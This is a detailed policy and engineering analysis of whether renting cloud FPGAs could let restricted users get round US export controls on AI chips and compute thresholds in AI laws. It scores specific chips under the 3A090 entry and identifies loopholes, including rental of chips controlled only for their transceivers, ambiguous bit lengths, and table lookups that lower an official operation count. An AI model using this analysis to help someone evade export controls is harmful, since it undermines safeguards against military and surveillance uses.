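# Cloud access to programmable accelerators and export controls on advanced AI chips

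## Programmable chips, cloud rental and what circumvention would require

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. Makers sell them ready-made for radar, telecommunications equipment, cars and data centres, and some cloud companies rent them out. An engineer can configure an FPGA to do the arithmetic of an AI model. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, and several laws impose duties relating to AI models trained with very large amounts of computation. A company that cannot buy the restricted chips might therefore try to rent FPGAs over the internet and configure them for AI work. Whether this would help depends on the engineering, what cloud companies offer and the wording of the rules.

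The chip restrictions date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, justified them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was putting vast resources into modernising its military and that advanced computing could help it develop weapons of mass destruction and commit human rights abuses. The law firm Thompson Hine, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), quotes a more specific list from the agency, which names nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and analysis, and surveillance. When BIS tightened the rules a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it again gave military modernisation as the main concern. The rules identify restricted chips mostly by measured performance,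 chiefly by a score called total processing performance (TPP).

### One multiplication on three kinds of chip

Most of the work in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which takes up to 90% of running time according to Taka (2026), *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning*, a doctoral dissertation on AI-oriented FPGAs and related chips. For example, a language model might represent a token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of 4,096 numbers and multiply it by a table of numbers set during training, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. To get one number of output, the chip multiplies each number in the list by the matching number in one column of the table and adds up the results. It repeats this for every column. The product takes about 16.8 million multiplications and nearly as many additions, and a mid-sized language model needs hundreds of such products for each token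 it generates. Very few of these operations have to wait for one another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) does this with thousands of small processors that follow instructions. A program divides the columns among them, and recent GPUs also have dedicated units that multiply small blocks of a matrix in a single operation. The user can run a different model by changing only the program. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, attribute the GPU's dominance as much to its mature software, above all NVIDIA's CUDA programming platform, as to the hardware.

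A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), has circuits fixed at manufacture for one kind of work. Google's TPU contains a grid of multipliers. Numbers enter at the edge and pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it in many multiplications. Such a chip uses little area or energy for reading instructions. Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators*, rank custom chips highest for speed and energy efficiency, but list as drawbacks their very high development cost, long design cycle, and circuits that cannot be changed after manufacture.

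An FPGA comes without a circuit for the job. The engineer describes one, perhaps a grid of multipliers like the TPU's, and loads it onto the chip. The list and the table then flow through that circuit much as they would through a custom chip. If the next model works better with 4-bit numbers, the engineer loads a different circuit. This flexibility has drawbacks too. Chatterjee and colleagues rate the FPGA's peak performance below that of both GPUs and custom chips, and say that programming one takes hardware expertise that most software developers lack.

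### Inside an FPGA

The smallest working part of an FPGA is the lookup table, a small memory that stores the output for every possible input. A table with two inputs stores four bits, as *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018) explains. With the bits 0, 0, 0, 1, it outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, the same table outputs a 1 only when the inputs differ. Programmable wiring joins the tables into larger circuits, and a big FPGA has hundreds of thousands of tables or more.

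A designer could build every multiplier out of lookup tables, but *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) reports that such logic is slower and needs more components than the same logic in fixed gates. The wiring takes up most of the programmable area, and the longest path between two blocks limits how fast the whole design can run. FPGA makers found early on that multipliers in particular used up the available logic. *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025) describes their remedy, which was to add "hard" blocks, small circuits fixed at manufacture and set among the programmable ones. DSP (digital signal processing) blocks multiply and add, while other hard blocks provide on-chip memory close to the arithmetic.

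The Agilex 7 chip in the spiking-network paper has 487,200 logic modules that work as lookup tables, 4,510 DSP blocks, and roughly 23 megabytes of on-chip memory. At one byte per number, the table in the example above takes 16.8 megabytes and just fits. If each DSP block did one multiplication per clock tick, the product would take about 3,700 ticks. A model with hundreds of such tables does not fit, so its numbers have to come from outside the chip. Some data-centre FPGAs therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package with a much wider connection than ordinary memory has. On one such card, AMD's Alveo U280, the HBM delivers about 460 gigabytes per second and the ordinary memory 38, according to Patel and Singh.

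Two designs that Taka studied have gone further towards fixed circuits, which cannot be rewired but give such chips much of their AI speed. AMD's Versal places an array of up to 400 small vector processors beside the programmable logic. Intel's Stratix 10 NX replaces the usual DSP blocks with "tensor blocks" built for the sums of products used in matrix multiplication.

A configuration file, called a bitstream, holds all the user's choices. *ARIANNA* (2025), a paper on customised programmable logic, explains that each bit sets some component, such as an entry in a lookup table or a switch in the wiring. Loading a new file gives the same chip a new circuit. Producing the file is the slow part, because software must place every piece of the design and route every wire. Patel and Singh count these long software runs among the main obstacles to using FPGAs for language models.

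### Running a model and training one

Inference means running a finished model. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's parameters (its learned numbers) from memory. With a single user, the chip uses each parameter only once per read, so its multipliers are idle most of the time. Patel and Singh describe the limit with a standard formula: achievable speed is at most the smaller of *P* and *B × I*, where *P* is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, *B* is the number of bytes it can read per second, and *I* is the number of operations it performs per byte read. For a model of 6.7 billion parameters at one byte each, the U280 can read the full set at most 69 times per second, which caps its output at 69 tokens per second. An H100, the NVIDIA GPU of 2022, reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so its cap is 500. Adding multipliers to either chip would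 not raise its cap, because the limit is memory speed.

Training sets the parameters. The model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the training program measures the error, works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change, updates them all, and moves to the next batch. Each time a parameter is read from memory, it is used for many tokens, so arithmetic speed matters more than in single-user inference. Total training computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 running at its full advertised rate, about 990 trillion operations per second, would take about 200 years to do this.

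Developers therefore divide a large training run among thousands of chips, which must exchange data constantly. The chips combine their corrections to the parameters after each batch, and if the model is too big for one chip's memory, they also exchange intermediate results partway through the batch. Every chip waits during these exchanges. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs exchange up to 1.8 terabytes per second each over dedicated links, and Google assembles its v5p TPUs in groups of up to 8,960. A 100-gigabit network cable carries roughly a hundredth of what one Blackwell GPU can exchange. Patel and Singh warn that even with good links, communication can dominate training time when developers split a model very finely.

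A chip's speed is hard to interpret without knowing its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits need smaller multipliers and less memory traffic. On the same AMD Versal chip, Taka reached 77 trillion operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers and 5.44 trillion with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can express both very large and very small values. Inference works well at low precision, and some methods compress parameters to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. Training is more sensitive to precision because it adds up many tiny corrections. It relies mainly on 16-bit floating-point numbers, though recent hardware also supports 8-bit floating-point formats. An FPGA's top speed with 8-bit whole numbers is therefore a poor guide to how well it would train a model.

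Users also get less than a chip's advertised peak, which assumes that every multiplier is busy on every clock cycle. AMD's MI300X, a GPU with an advertised peak of 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, reached about 620 trillion in an independent test that Patel and Singh cite, mostly because its software was immature. On FPGAs the gap depends even more on the engineer, who has to arrange the data movement, on-chip memory and physical layout. Taka's design ran 8-bit matrix multiplication up to 2.19 times as fast as the best earlier approach on the same kind of Versal chip. That gain came entirely from a specialist's design work on a single operation, and running a whole model brings further losses.

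### What a cloud customer rents

A cloud provider owns and houses the chips and runs the power and the network. The customer rents time on a server with chips attached, logs in remotely through an account, sends programs and data, and collects the results. The customer supplies the software for a rented GPU, and may also supply the configuration file for a rented FPGA if the provider allows it.

Many cloud providers use FPGAs without letting customers program them. Microsoft has put FPGAs in most of its Azure data centres, according to the Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*, and its Brainwave project ran neural networks on them for Bing search. Bing users benefit from those chips but cannot reprogram them. A cloud can therefore contain far more FPGAs than a customer could use for its own AI work.

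The provider also controls the things a large training run depends on: how many machines a customer can rent at once, how close together they are, how they are connected and whether the service continues.

Export controls developed around shipments, which made rental awkward for them because nothing physically crosses a border when a customer rents a chip. The national-security worry is the same, since a rented chip does the same calculations as a purchased one. BIS has responded with a remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the rule as extending the controls to computing power supplied remotely through foreign data centres.

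### Four conditions and three uses

For rented FPGAs to get a restricted user round the chip controls, four things have to hold together:

1. The chip performs well enough at the task the user has in mind.
2. The user can rent enough of these chips and connect them.
3. The rules do not reach the rental.
4. The route is better than the others open to the same user.

If any one of these conditions fails, the route is closed or pointless. For example, a gap in the rules is of little use if it covers only chips that are too slow. Each condition also needs separate evidence. Running a language model on a single FPGA card provides some evidence about performance, but none about supply.

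The first two conditions trade off against each other. Taka's 77 trillion 8-bit operations per second is about a thirteenth of the H100's advertised rate, even though the H100's figure is for 16-bit numbers. A user could try to make up the difference by renting more cards, but each added card needs its share of memory traffic and a link to the others, so weaker chips place a heavier load on the network.

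The fourth condition is easy to overlook because a workable route can still go unused. A restricted user may be able to buy Chinese chips or rent GPUs abroad. It may even get a licence for American chips, since BIS's January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. FPGAs would have to beat these options even with the cost of the engineers included.

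How demanding the conditions are depends on what the user wants to do. Running an existing model may take one card or a handful, works at low precision and, for a small model, needs no fast links. Adapting a small model means training it further on a modest amount of new text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of text, the rule of thumb gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or some 80 minutes on one H100 at its full rate. FPGAs could be many times slower and still finish in a tolerable time, provided that somebody had built the circuits for training. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability, takes far more computation. The Llama 3 run above took over a million times as much as this small adaptation, and public estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed, are higher, at around 10²⁵ FLOP. At that scale, the supply of chips and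 the links between them matter as much as the capabilities of the chip itself.

The lighter uses can still be harmful. Two of the purposes that BIS named in 2022, surveillance and intelligence analysis, may need only a trained model and enough chips to run it.

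## What chip limits and compute thresholds count

Export controls on chips rate each chip by its maximum speed, while most laws on AI models count the total operations in a training run. Switching to slower chips can take a company outside the export controls, but it does not reduce the number of operations needed to train its model.

### How 3A090 scores a chip

The US control list covers advanced AI chips in entry 3A090 and computers containing them in entry 4A090. The original 3A090, from October 2022, set thresholds for both calculation speed and communication speed. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it applied only to chips that had, or were "programmable to have", a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. NVIDIA then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 GPU with a slower link. BIS later wrote, in *Implementation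 of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), that it had learned some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips those limits covered. In 2023 BIS replaced the original thresholds with a simpler calculation that doesn't include communication speed.

The calculation begins with total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

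MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which the formula counts as two operations to match makers' data sheets. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or with 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest TPP counts. Many AI chips run faster when some of the numbers in a matrix are zero, because they can skip those multiplications, but TPP must be calculated from the speed without skipping.

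Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only logic made with non-planar transistors counts towards the area. These are the three-dimensional transistors that manufacturers have used in most advanced chips since about the 16-nanometre generation. The two measures together decide whether 3A090 covers a data-centre chip:

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
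|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a.1 |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a.2 |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | b.1 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | b.2 |

3A090 does not cover a chip that scores below 1,600, whatever its size. It covers a chip that scores exactly 1,600 only if the chip's countable area is 500 square millimetres or less. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. Exporters may be able to use a licence exception for data-centre chips in paragraph b that is not available for those in paragraph a.

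BIS scores each chip separately, adding up the processing units on one integrated circuit. Entry 4A090 applies to a computer only if it contains a chip that meets the limits. A server with eight cards below the threshold is therefore no more restricted under these entries than a server with one, even though the eight together may do more arithmetic than a covered chip.

Two notes to entry 3A090 matter for FPGAs. One exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which could include an FPGA for cars or radar. The other lists the kinds of chip that the entry includes, among them GPUs, TPUs, custom chips and field-programmable logic devices, the class to which FPGAs belong. An FPGA that reaches the limits is therefore covered like any other chip.

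The remote access rule of November 2026 added a control on data centres, required licences for more destinations, tightened conditions for chip factories and repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That summary lists no new values for TPP or performance density.

### Four chips scored

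NVIDIA advertises the fastest version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with zero-skipping. Without it, the figure is about 990 trillion, or 495 MacTOPS. The TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the limit in paragraph a.1. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed and halves the bit length, so the TPP stays the same. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that the remote access rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each, which is close to the figure above.

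The VCK5000 is a data-centre card built around AMD's Versal chip with 400 vector processors. AMD advertised it at 145 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 145 × 8 = 1,160. Intel advertised the Stratix 10 NX, the FPGA with tensor blocks, at 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 143 × 8 = 1,144. Neither calculation multiplies by 2 because a data sheet's operations per second already include that factor.

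AMD's Alveo V80 is a newer card without the vector processors, so most of its arithmetic capacity lies in its DSP blocks. AMD's *Alveo V80 Data Center Accelerator Cards Data Sheet* (2024) gives their number as 10,848. Each block can do three 8-bit multiply-accumulate steps per clock tick, or one step on 32-bit floating-point numbers. Suppose that the clock runs at one gigahertz, which is roughly what such blocks can manage:

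- With 8-bit numbers, the chip does 10,848 × 3 × 1 billion steps per second, or 32.5 MacTOPS. The TPP is 2 × 32.5 × 8, or about 521.
- With 32-bit numbers, it does 10.8 MacTOPS, and the TPP is 2 × 10.848 × 32, or about 694.

The higher figure counts, although the 8-bit mode is more useful for running a language model. Doubling the clock speed would still leave the score below 1,600.

| Chip | Peak rate used (trillion operations per second) | Bits | TPP | Covered by 3A090? |
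|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 | Yes, a.1 |
| AMD VCK5000 (Versal) | 145 | 8 | 1,160 | No |
| Intel Stratix 10 NX | 143 | 8 | 1,144 | No |
| AMD Alveo V80, DSP blocks only | 22 | 32 | 694 | No |

The three FPGA products fall short on TPP alone, so neither their area nor the data-centre exemption matters. The V80 could not use the exemption anyway, because AMD describes the card as designed for servers "on-prem or in the cloud". But a Versal chip about 40% faster than the one on the VCK5000 would exceed a TPP of 1,600, and whether it was controlled would then depend on its performance density.

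These scores use peak speeds. The 77 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Taka reached on a Versal chip would score only 616. GPUs also fall short of their peak speeds in real use, but the H100's peak score is nearly 14 times the VCK5000's.

TPP also leaves out memory speed, which limits how fast a chip can run a language model for a single user. The V80's high-bandwidth memory delivers up to 820 gigabytes per second, according to AMD, against 3,350 for the H100. The H100's TPP is about 23 times the V80's, but its memory is only about four times as fast. Memory speed limits the V80 to 122 tokens per second on the 6.7-billion-parameter model from the previous section. Paragraph c of 3A090 controls fast memory but excludes memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. That exclusion covers the V80's memory.

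### Peak speed when the user designs the circuit

A GPU has a fixed number of multipliers, so its peak performance follows from that number and the clock speed. An FPGA has a fixed number of DSP blocks, but its lookup tables can also be configured as multipliers, and how many depends on the design.

The V80 has 2.6 million lookup tables. If an 8-bit multiply-accumulate circuit takes 80 of them and runs at half a gigahertz, the tables provide 32,500 such circuits, which add 260 to the chip's TPP. The DSP blocks in 8-bit mode bring the total to about 780, still less than half of 1,600.

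A design that uses very short numbers can score higher on the same chip, because the circuitry in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the bit length, while TPP rises only in proportion to it. Some experimental networks use only the values +1 and −1, so each number fits in one bit, and multiplying two of them only requires checking whether the bits match. If each one-bit multiply-accumulate unit took 1.5 lookup tables, the V80 would have room for about 1.7 million units. Running at half a gigahertz, they would give the chip a TPP of about 1,730. 3A090 would then cover the chip if its countable area were below about 540 square millimetres.

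Nobody could reach this figure in practice, because software cannot use every lookup table and still route all the wires at full speed. One-bit arithmetic is also poorly suited to training large models. But the rule refers to the maximum speed "theoretically possible", and on an FPGA that maximum depends on which circuits one assumes.

The next sentence of the rule avoids this problem by defining the peak as the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material. FPGA makers usually base such claims on the hard blocks, so regulators can look up a stable number, and a better circuit does not change a chip's legal status. Taka's faster design for the Versal, for example, did not change the maker's advertised peak. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on what the maker chooses to advertise.

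Even a published number can be ambiguous. Intel advertised the Stratix 10 NX at the same 143 trillion operations per second for a format called block floating point 16. In this format, a group of numbers shares one exponent, which sets their scale, and the multipliers take 8-bit inputs. BIS defines bit length by the inputs to the multiplication, so 8 seems the right figure. Using the 16 in the format's name instead would double the TPP to 2,288, and the chip would then be covered if its countable area were 715 square millimetres or less.

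The wording of the older rules suggests that BIS could address programmability more directly. The 2022 version of 3A090 used the phrase "programmable to have" for transfer rates, and a separate entry for chips that digitise and process analogue signals covers those that "perform or are programmable to perform" certain functions. The present TPP formula contains no such phrase. One can argue that any possible configuration should count even without it, because the formula already refers to a theoretical maximum and the entry names programmable devices. The opposing argument is that the entry applies to chips "having" processing units, and a lookup table becomes part of a multiplier only when somebody configures it. Because classification relies on manufacturers' claims, an exporter can classify a chip without settling this question.

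Performance has been hard for BIS to verify even for fixed chips. In 2025 BIS wrote that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from its design file and that customers may misstate it to the factory. It therefore added a presumption, binding on factories and packaging companies, that advanced chips above certain transistor counts fall under 3A090. A factory can check a transistor count more easily than performance. For FPGAs, though, the count is a poor guide to AI performance because many of the transistors are in the wiring and configuration memory. The VU19P, an FPGA that Xilinx (now part of AMD) announced in 2019, has about 35 billion transistors, but its 3,840 DSP blocks would score only about 200 at one gigahertz. A factory can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from an approved chip designer, in which case the outcome again depends on the designer's figures.

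### The older control on FPGAs

Long before the AI chip rules, the United States controlled FPGAs under a different entry, 3A001.a.7. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* of 2001 applied it to chips with the equivalent of more than 30,000 simple logic gates, a size that ordinary FPGAs have long since passed. By 2020 the test had changed from the amount of logic to the capacity for moving data in and out. In BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020), which follows a list agreed among several dozen countries, the entry covers a programmable chip with either of these features:

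- more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, meaning connections that use one signal wire each;
- transceivers (high-speed serial links) that can send a combined 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction.

The second test is based on the number of transceivers multiplied by their peak speed. The V80 has 32 transceivers at 32.75 gigabits per second and 16 at 56, for a total of 1,944 gigabits per second, nearly four times the limit. Intel lists its Stratix 10 GX 2800, which is related to the NX but lacks its tensor blocks, under this entry. It has 96 transceivers at up to 28.3 gigabits per second, for a total of about 2,717 gigabits per second.

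A large data-centre FPGA can thus be outside 3A090 and still need a licence for shipment to China. BIS controls the whole of 3A001 for national-security reasons, and in 2020 it abolished the exception that had let some controlled goods go to civil users without a licence. A Chinese company that wants to own V80 cards therefore faces a licence requirement that doesn't depend on their TPP.

This obstacle does not automatically apply to rental. According to the National Law Review, the remote access rule covers 3A090, 4A090 and related entries for products that meet the same performance limits. It does not cover a chip that is on the control list only because of its transceivers.

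### Thresholds on training computation

Laws on AI models start from the model and ask how much computation went into it. The main thresholds are these:

| Measure | Threshold | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ in total | floating-point |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ in total | whole-number or floating-point |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ in total | whole-number or floating-point |
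| US Executive Order 14110, models (revoked) | 10²⁶ in total | whole-number or floating-point |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10²⁰ per second | whole-number or floating-point |

Crossing a compute threshold creates duties but does not make the model illegal. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about them, and places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. The EU duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, so they would not apply to a restricted firm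 that serves only Chinese users, whichever chips it used.

None of the thresholds on total computation depends on the type of chip. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American ones. If Meta had used FPGAs, training would have taken far longer or needed far more chips, but the numbers of parameters and tokens, and therefore the total, would have been the same. Dividing the work among several cloud providers would not change the total either. SB 53 counts the computation for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run.

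The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models describe two ways to estimate the total. One works from the model's architecture, and for most language models this leads to the same rule of thumb. The other works from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

For example, 1,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their peak do about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Utilisation is the share of its peak that a chip achieves, so multiplying it by the peak gives the chip's actual speed. An FPGA's peak is uncertain, but this does not affect the total as long as the developer uses the same peak to calculate utilisation. A chip that does 40 trillion operations per second contributes the same amount whether its owner calls this 40% of 100 trillion or 80% of 50 trillion. The export score uses only the peak,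 so it has no such correction.

The EU text defines its unit as a mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, while the American state laws name both floating-point and whole numbers. FPGAs are relatively good at whole-number arithmetic, and a developer who managed to train a model entirely with whole numbers could argue that hardly any of the work counted under the EU definition. This loophole is narrow, because large-scale training still relies on floating-point formats and the architecture method gives the same result for both kinds of number. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of parameters and the size of its training data.

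Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold that did depend on hardware. Companies had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, if its machines were in one data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order did not specify a precision. The threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about half as many at 8-bit. Reaching it with VCK5000 cards would have taken about 690,000 of them, and a cluster whose links ran at exactly 100 gigabits per second fell outside the definition. Slower chips or slower links could have kept a cluster unreported, but would also have made it worse for training.

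Export law briefly had its own compute threshold. In January 2025, BIS created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The remote access rule then removed 4E091 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### Whether a table lookup counts as an operation

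A developer might try to lower the operation count by looking up stored answers instead of computing them. LUT-LLM, a system that runs language models on an FPGA, does this for much of its work. If lookups did not count as operations, a large and capable model could in principle have a low official count.

In the previous section's example, multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 table takes about 33.6 million operations with ordinary arithmetic. The lookup method first divides the list into 1,024 groups of four numbers. It compares each group with, say, 16 stored patterns and picks the closest. For every pattern and every column, the memory already holds the result of multiplying the pattern by the matching four numbers in the column. For each column, the chip reads the results for the chosen patterns and adds them up.

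This takes about 4.2 million reads and 4.2 million additions, plus some 130,000 operations to find the closest patterns. The answer is approximate, because the patterns only resemble the original numbers. There are three plausible totals:

- about 4.3 million, counting only the arithmetic that remains;
- about 8.5 million, counting each read as one operation;
- about 33.6 million, counting the arithmetic that the lookups replace.

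If a developer could do every multiplication in a training run this way, a run that would ordinarily take 4 × 10²⁵ operations would come to about 5 × 10²⁴ by the lowest count, half the EU threshold. Counting the reads would put the run almost exactly on the threshold, and counting the replaced arithmetic would put it at four times the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines do not clearly settle which of the three totals applies. Their architecture method, in its usual form, yields the highest total because it depends only on parameters and tokens. A provider could object that the formula assumes ordinary matrix multiplication and that the guidelines are meant to estimate the computation actually used. The hardware method does not settle the dispute, since one must decide what counts as an operation before measuring how many the chip performs. The Act's definition includes "assignment", which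 could cover copying a stored floating-point result into a running total but would not cover reading a stored whole number. SB 53 names the two kinds of operation but does not define "operation".

One good reason not to exempt lookups altogether is that even an ordinary multiplier consists of table lookups if it is built from an FPGA's programmable logic. If these did not count, the same multiplication would count in a DSP block but not in the logic next to it. A sensible count therefore has to depend on the calculation, not on the circuit that performs it. Under that principle, exact replacements count, such as a table that holds the product of every pair of 8-bit numbers. The answer is less clear for the method above, where one read replaces several multiplications and additions and gives only an approximate result. A developer could argue with some justification that the model really does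 need less computation, much as it would with a more efficient algorithm.

This route is harder to use for training. Most lookup methods start with a model already trained with ordinary arithmetic, and those operations count in full. Using lookups from the start would mean recalculating the stored results each time training changed the parameters. With large batches that would add little arithmetic, but training would have to work with approximate corrections as well as approximate predictions. A method that reduces the arithmetic needed to run a finished model does not show that training can work this way.

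TPP, the export score, counts only multiply-accumulate steps, not lookups, so a chip built to read stored answers very quickly could score low and still run models well. Using lookups on an existing FPGA makes no legal difference, because the chip's score is based on the maker's advertised peak, not on what the user loads onto it.

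## Circuit comparisons between programmable and custom chips

For the same calculation, an FPGA needs more silicon, takes longer and uses more energy than a custom chip. Engineers measure these differences by building the same design on an FPGA and in fixed circuits. The results give a rough idea of how many FPGAs it would take to replace a custom chip, and how much a good design could reduce the FPGA's disadvantage.

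### The first systematic measurement

Early estimates of the extra area that programmable chips need ranged from about 7 times to 88 times, and most relied on rough gate counts or a single circuit. Kuon and Rose made the first systematic measurement in *Measuring the Gap between FPGAs and ASICs* (2006), using 23 circuits. The smallest was a multiplier that needed 68 lookup tables. The two largest, one of them a ray tracer for computer graphics, each needed more than 16,000. The set also included encryption units, signal filters, an Ethernet controller and a small processor.

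Both versions of every circuit used 90-nanometre technology, so neither had the advantage of a newer manufacturing process. Kuon and Rose used Altera's Stratix II for the FPGA versions and designed the custom versions with standard cells, ready-made gates that design software arranges into a chip layout. They analysed the timing and power of these layouts in detail but did not manufacture the chips. They started both versions from the same source code and rejected any circuit for which the two sets of design software produced noticeably different numbers of storage elements.

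Kuon and Rose (2007), in a longer article with the same title, refined the method. Packing the FPGA logic more tightly helped to bring the average area gap for circuits without hard blocks down from 40 to 35. The table gives the revised averages, as multiples of the custom version:

| Parts of the FPGA used | Area | Delay, fastest FPGA grade | Delay, slowest grade | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
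| Lookup-table logic only | 35 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Logic and hard multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 12 |
| Logic and hard memory | 33 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 14 |
| Logic, multipliers and memory | 18 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

Individual circuits varied widely around the averages, with area gaps from 17 to 54 among the logic-only circuits. The table has two columns for delay because FPGA makers test finished chips and sort them by speed. Custom chips usually have to meet their speed target even when manufacturing turns out badly, so Kuon and Rose suggest that the slowest FPGA grade may be the fairer comparison.

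The area figures understate the FPGA's disadvantage because they count only the blocks that each circuit used. Anyone who buys or rents an FPGA gets the whole chip, with the maker's fixed mix of logic, multipliers and memory. Kuon and Rose compared dynamic power, the power a chip uses when its signals change, with both versions running at 33 megahertz so that they did the same work in the same time. They also tried to compare leakage, the power a chip loses even when idle, but found a gap of 87 times under typical conditions and 5.4 times under worst-case ones, and drew no conclusion.

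### Where the gap comes from

Most of an FPGA's programmable area does no calculating. Using a model of a commercial FPGA, Kuon and Rose calculated that lookup tables and flip-flops (one-bit stores) took up only 3.4% of the area. The rest contained the parts that make the connections programmable: spare wires, switches, and memory cells that hold the switch settings. A custom chip uses fixed metal wires instead. If the working parts are about the same size on both chips, the FPGA has to be at least 100 ÷ 3.4, or about 29, times as large, which is close to the measured 35.

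The switches also lower the chip's clock speed. A signal that would travel along a direct wire on a custom chip passes through several switches on an FPGA, and each adds a delay. Switches and longer wires add electrical load, which takes energy to charge whenever a signal changes.

A hard multiplier avoids most of the area cost because it is built much like a multiplier on a custom chip. Hard blocks therefore halve the area gap in the table, but they barely change the delay because signals still have to cross the programmable wiring to reach them. Some circuits even ran slower with hard multipliers, either because the blocks sit in fixed positions or because the circuit needed a different number size from the one the blocks were built for.

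Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every block on the Stratix II would need only 4.7 times the area of a custom version. As a simplified example, suppose 60% of a 100-square-millimetre FPGA is ordinary logic that takes 35 times the area of its custom equivalent, and 40% is hard blocks that take twice the area of theirs. A custom chip could do the same work in 60/35 + 40/2 = 21.7 square millimetres, so the FPGA is 4.6 times as large overall. Kuon and Rose's estimate is a best case, since few designs use every type of block in the proportions the maker chose.

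### What the gaps mean at a fixed power budget

A hypothetical custom circuit takes up 100 square millimetres, uses 100 watts and does 100 trillion operations per second. A programmable version would have 18 times the area, 3.0 times the delay and 7.1 times the power, based on the gaps for circuits that use both kinds of hard block.

| Version | Area (mm²) | Power (watts) | Operations per second (trillions) |
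|---|---|---|---|
| Custom circuit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One copy on an FPGA | 1,800 | 237 | 33 |
| FPGA limited to 100 watts | 760 | 100 | 14 |
| FPGA matching the custom speed | 5,400 | 710 | 100 |

Compared with a custom circuit that performs 100 trillion operations per second at 100 watts, one copy of the circuit on an FPGA needs 18 times the area and runs at a third of the speed, so matching the custom circuit's speed would take three copies. Each operation takes 7.1 times the energy, so a single copy draws 237 watts. Limited to 100 watts, the FPGA can perform only about 14 trillion operations per second (100 ÷ 7.1), and even that requires more than seven times the custom circuit's area.

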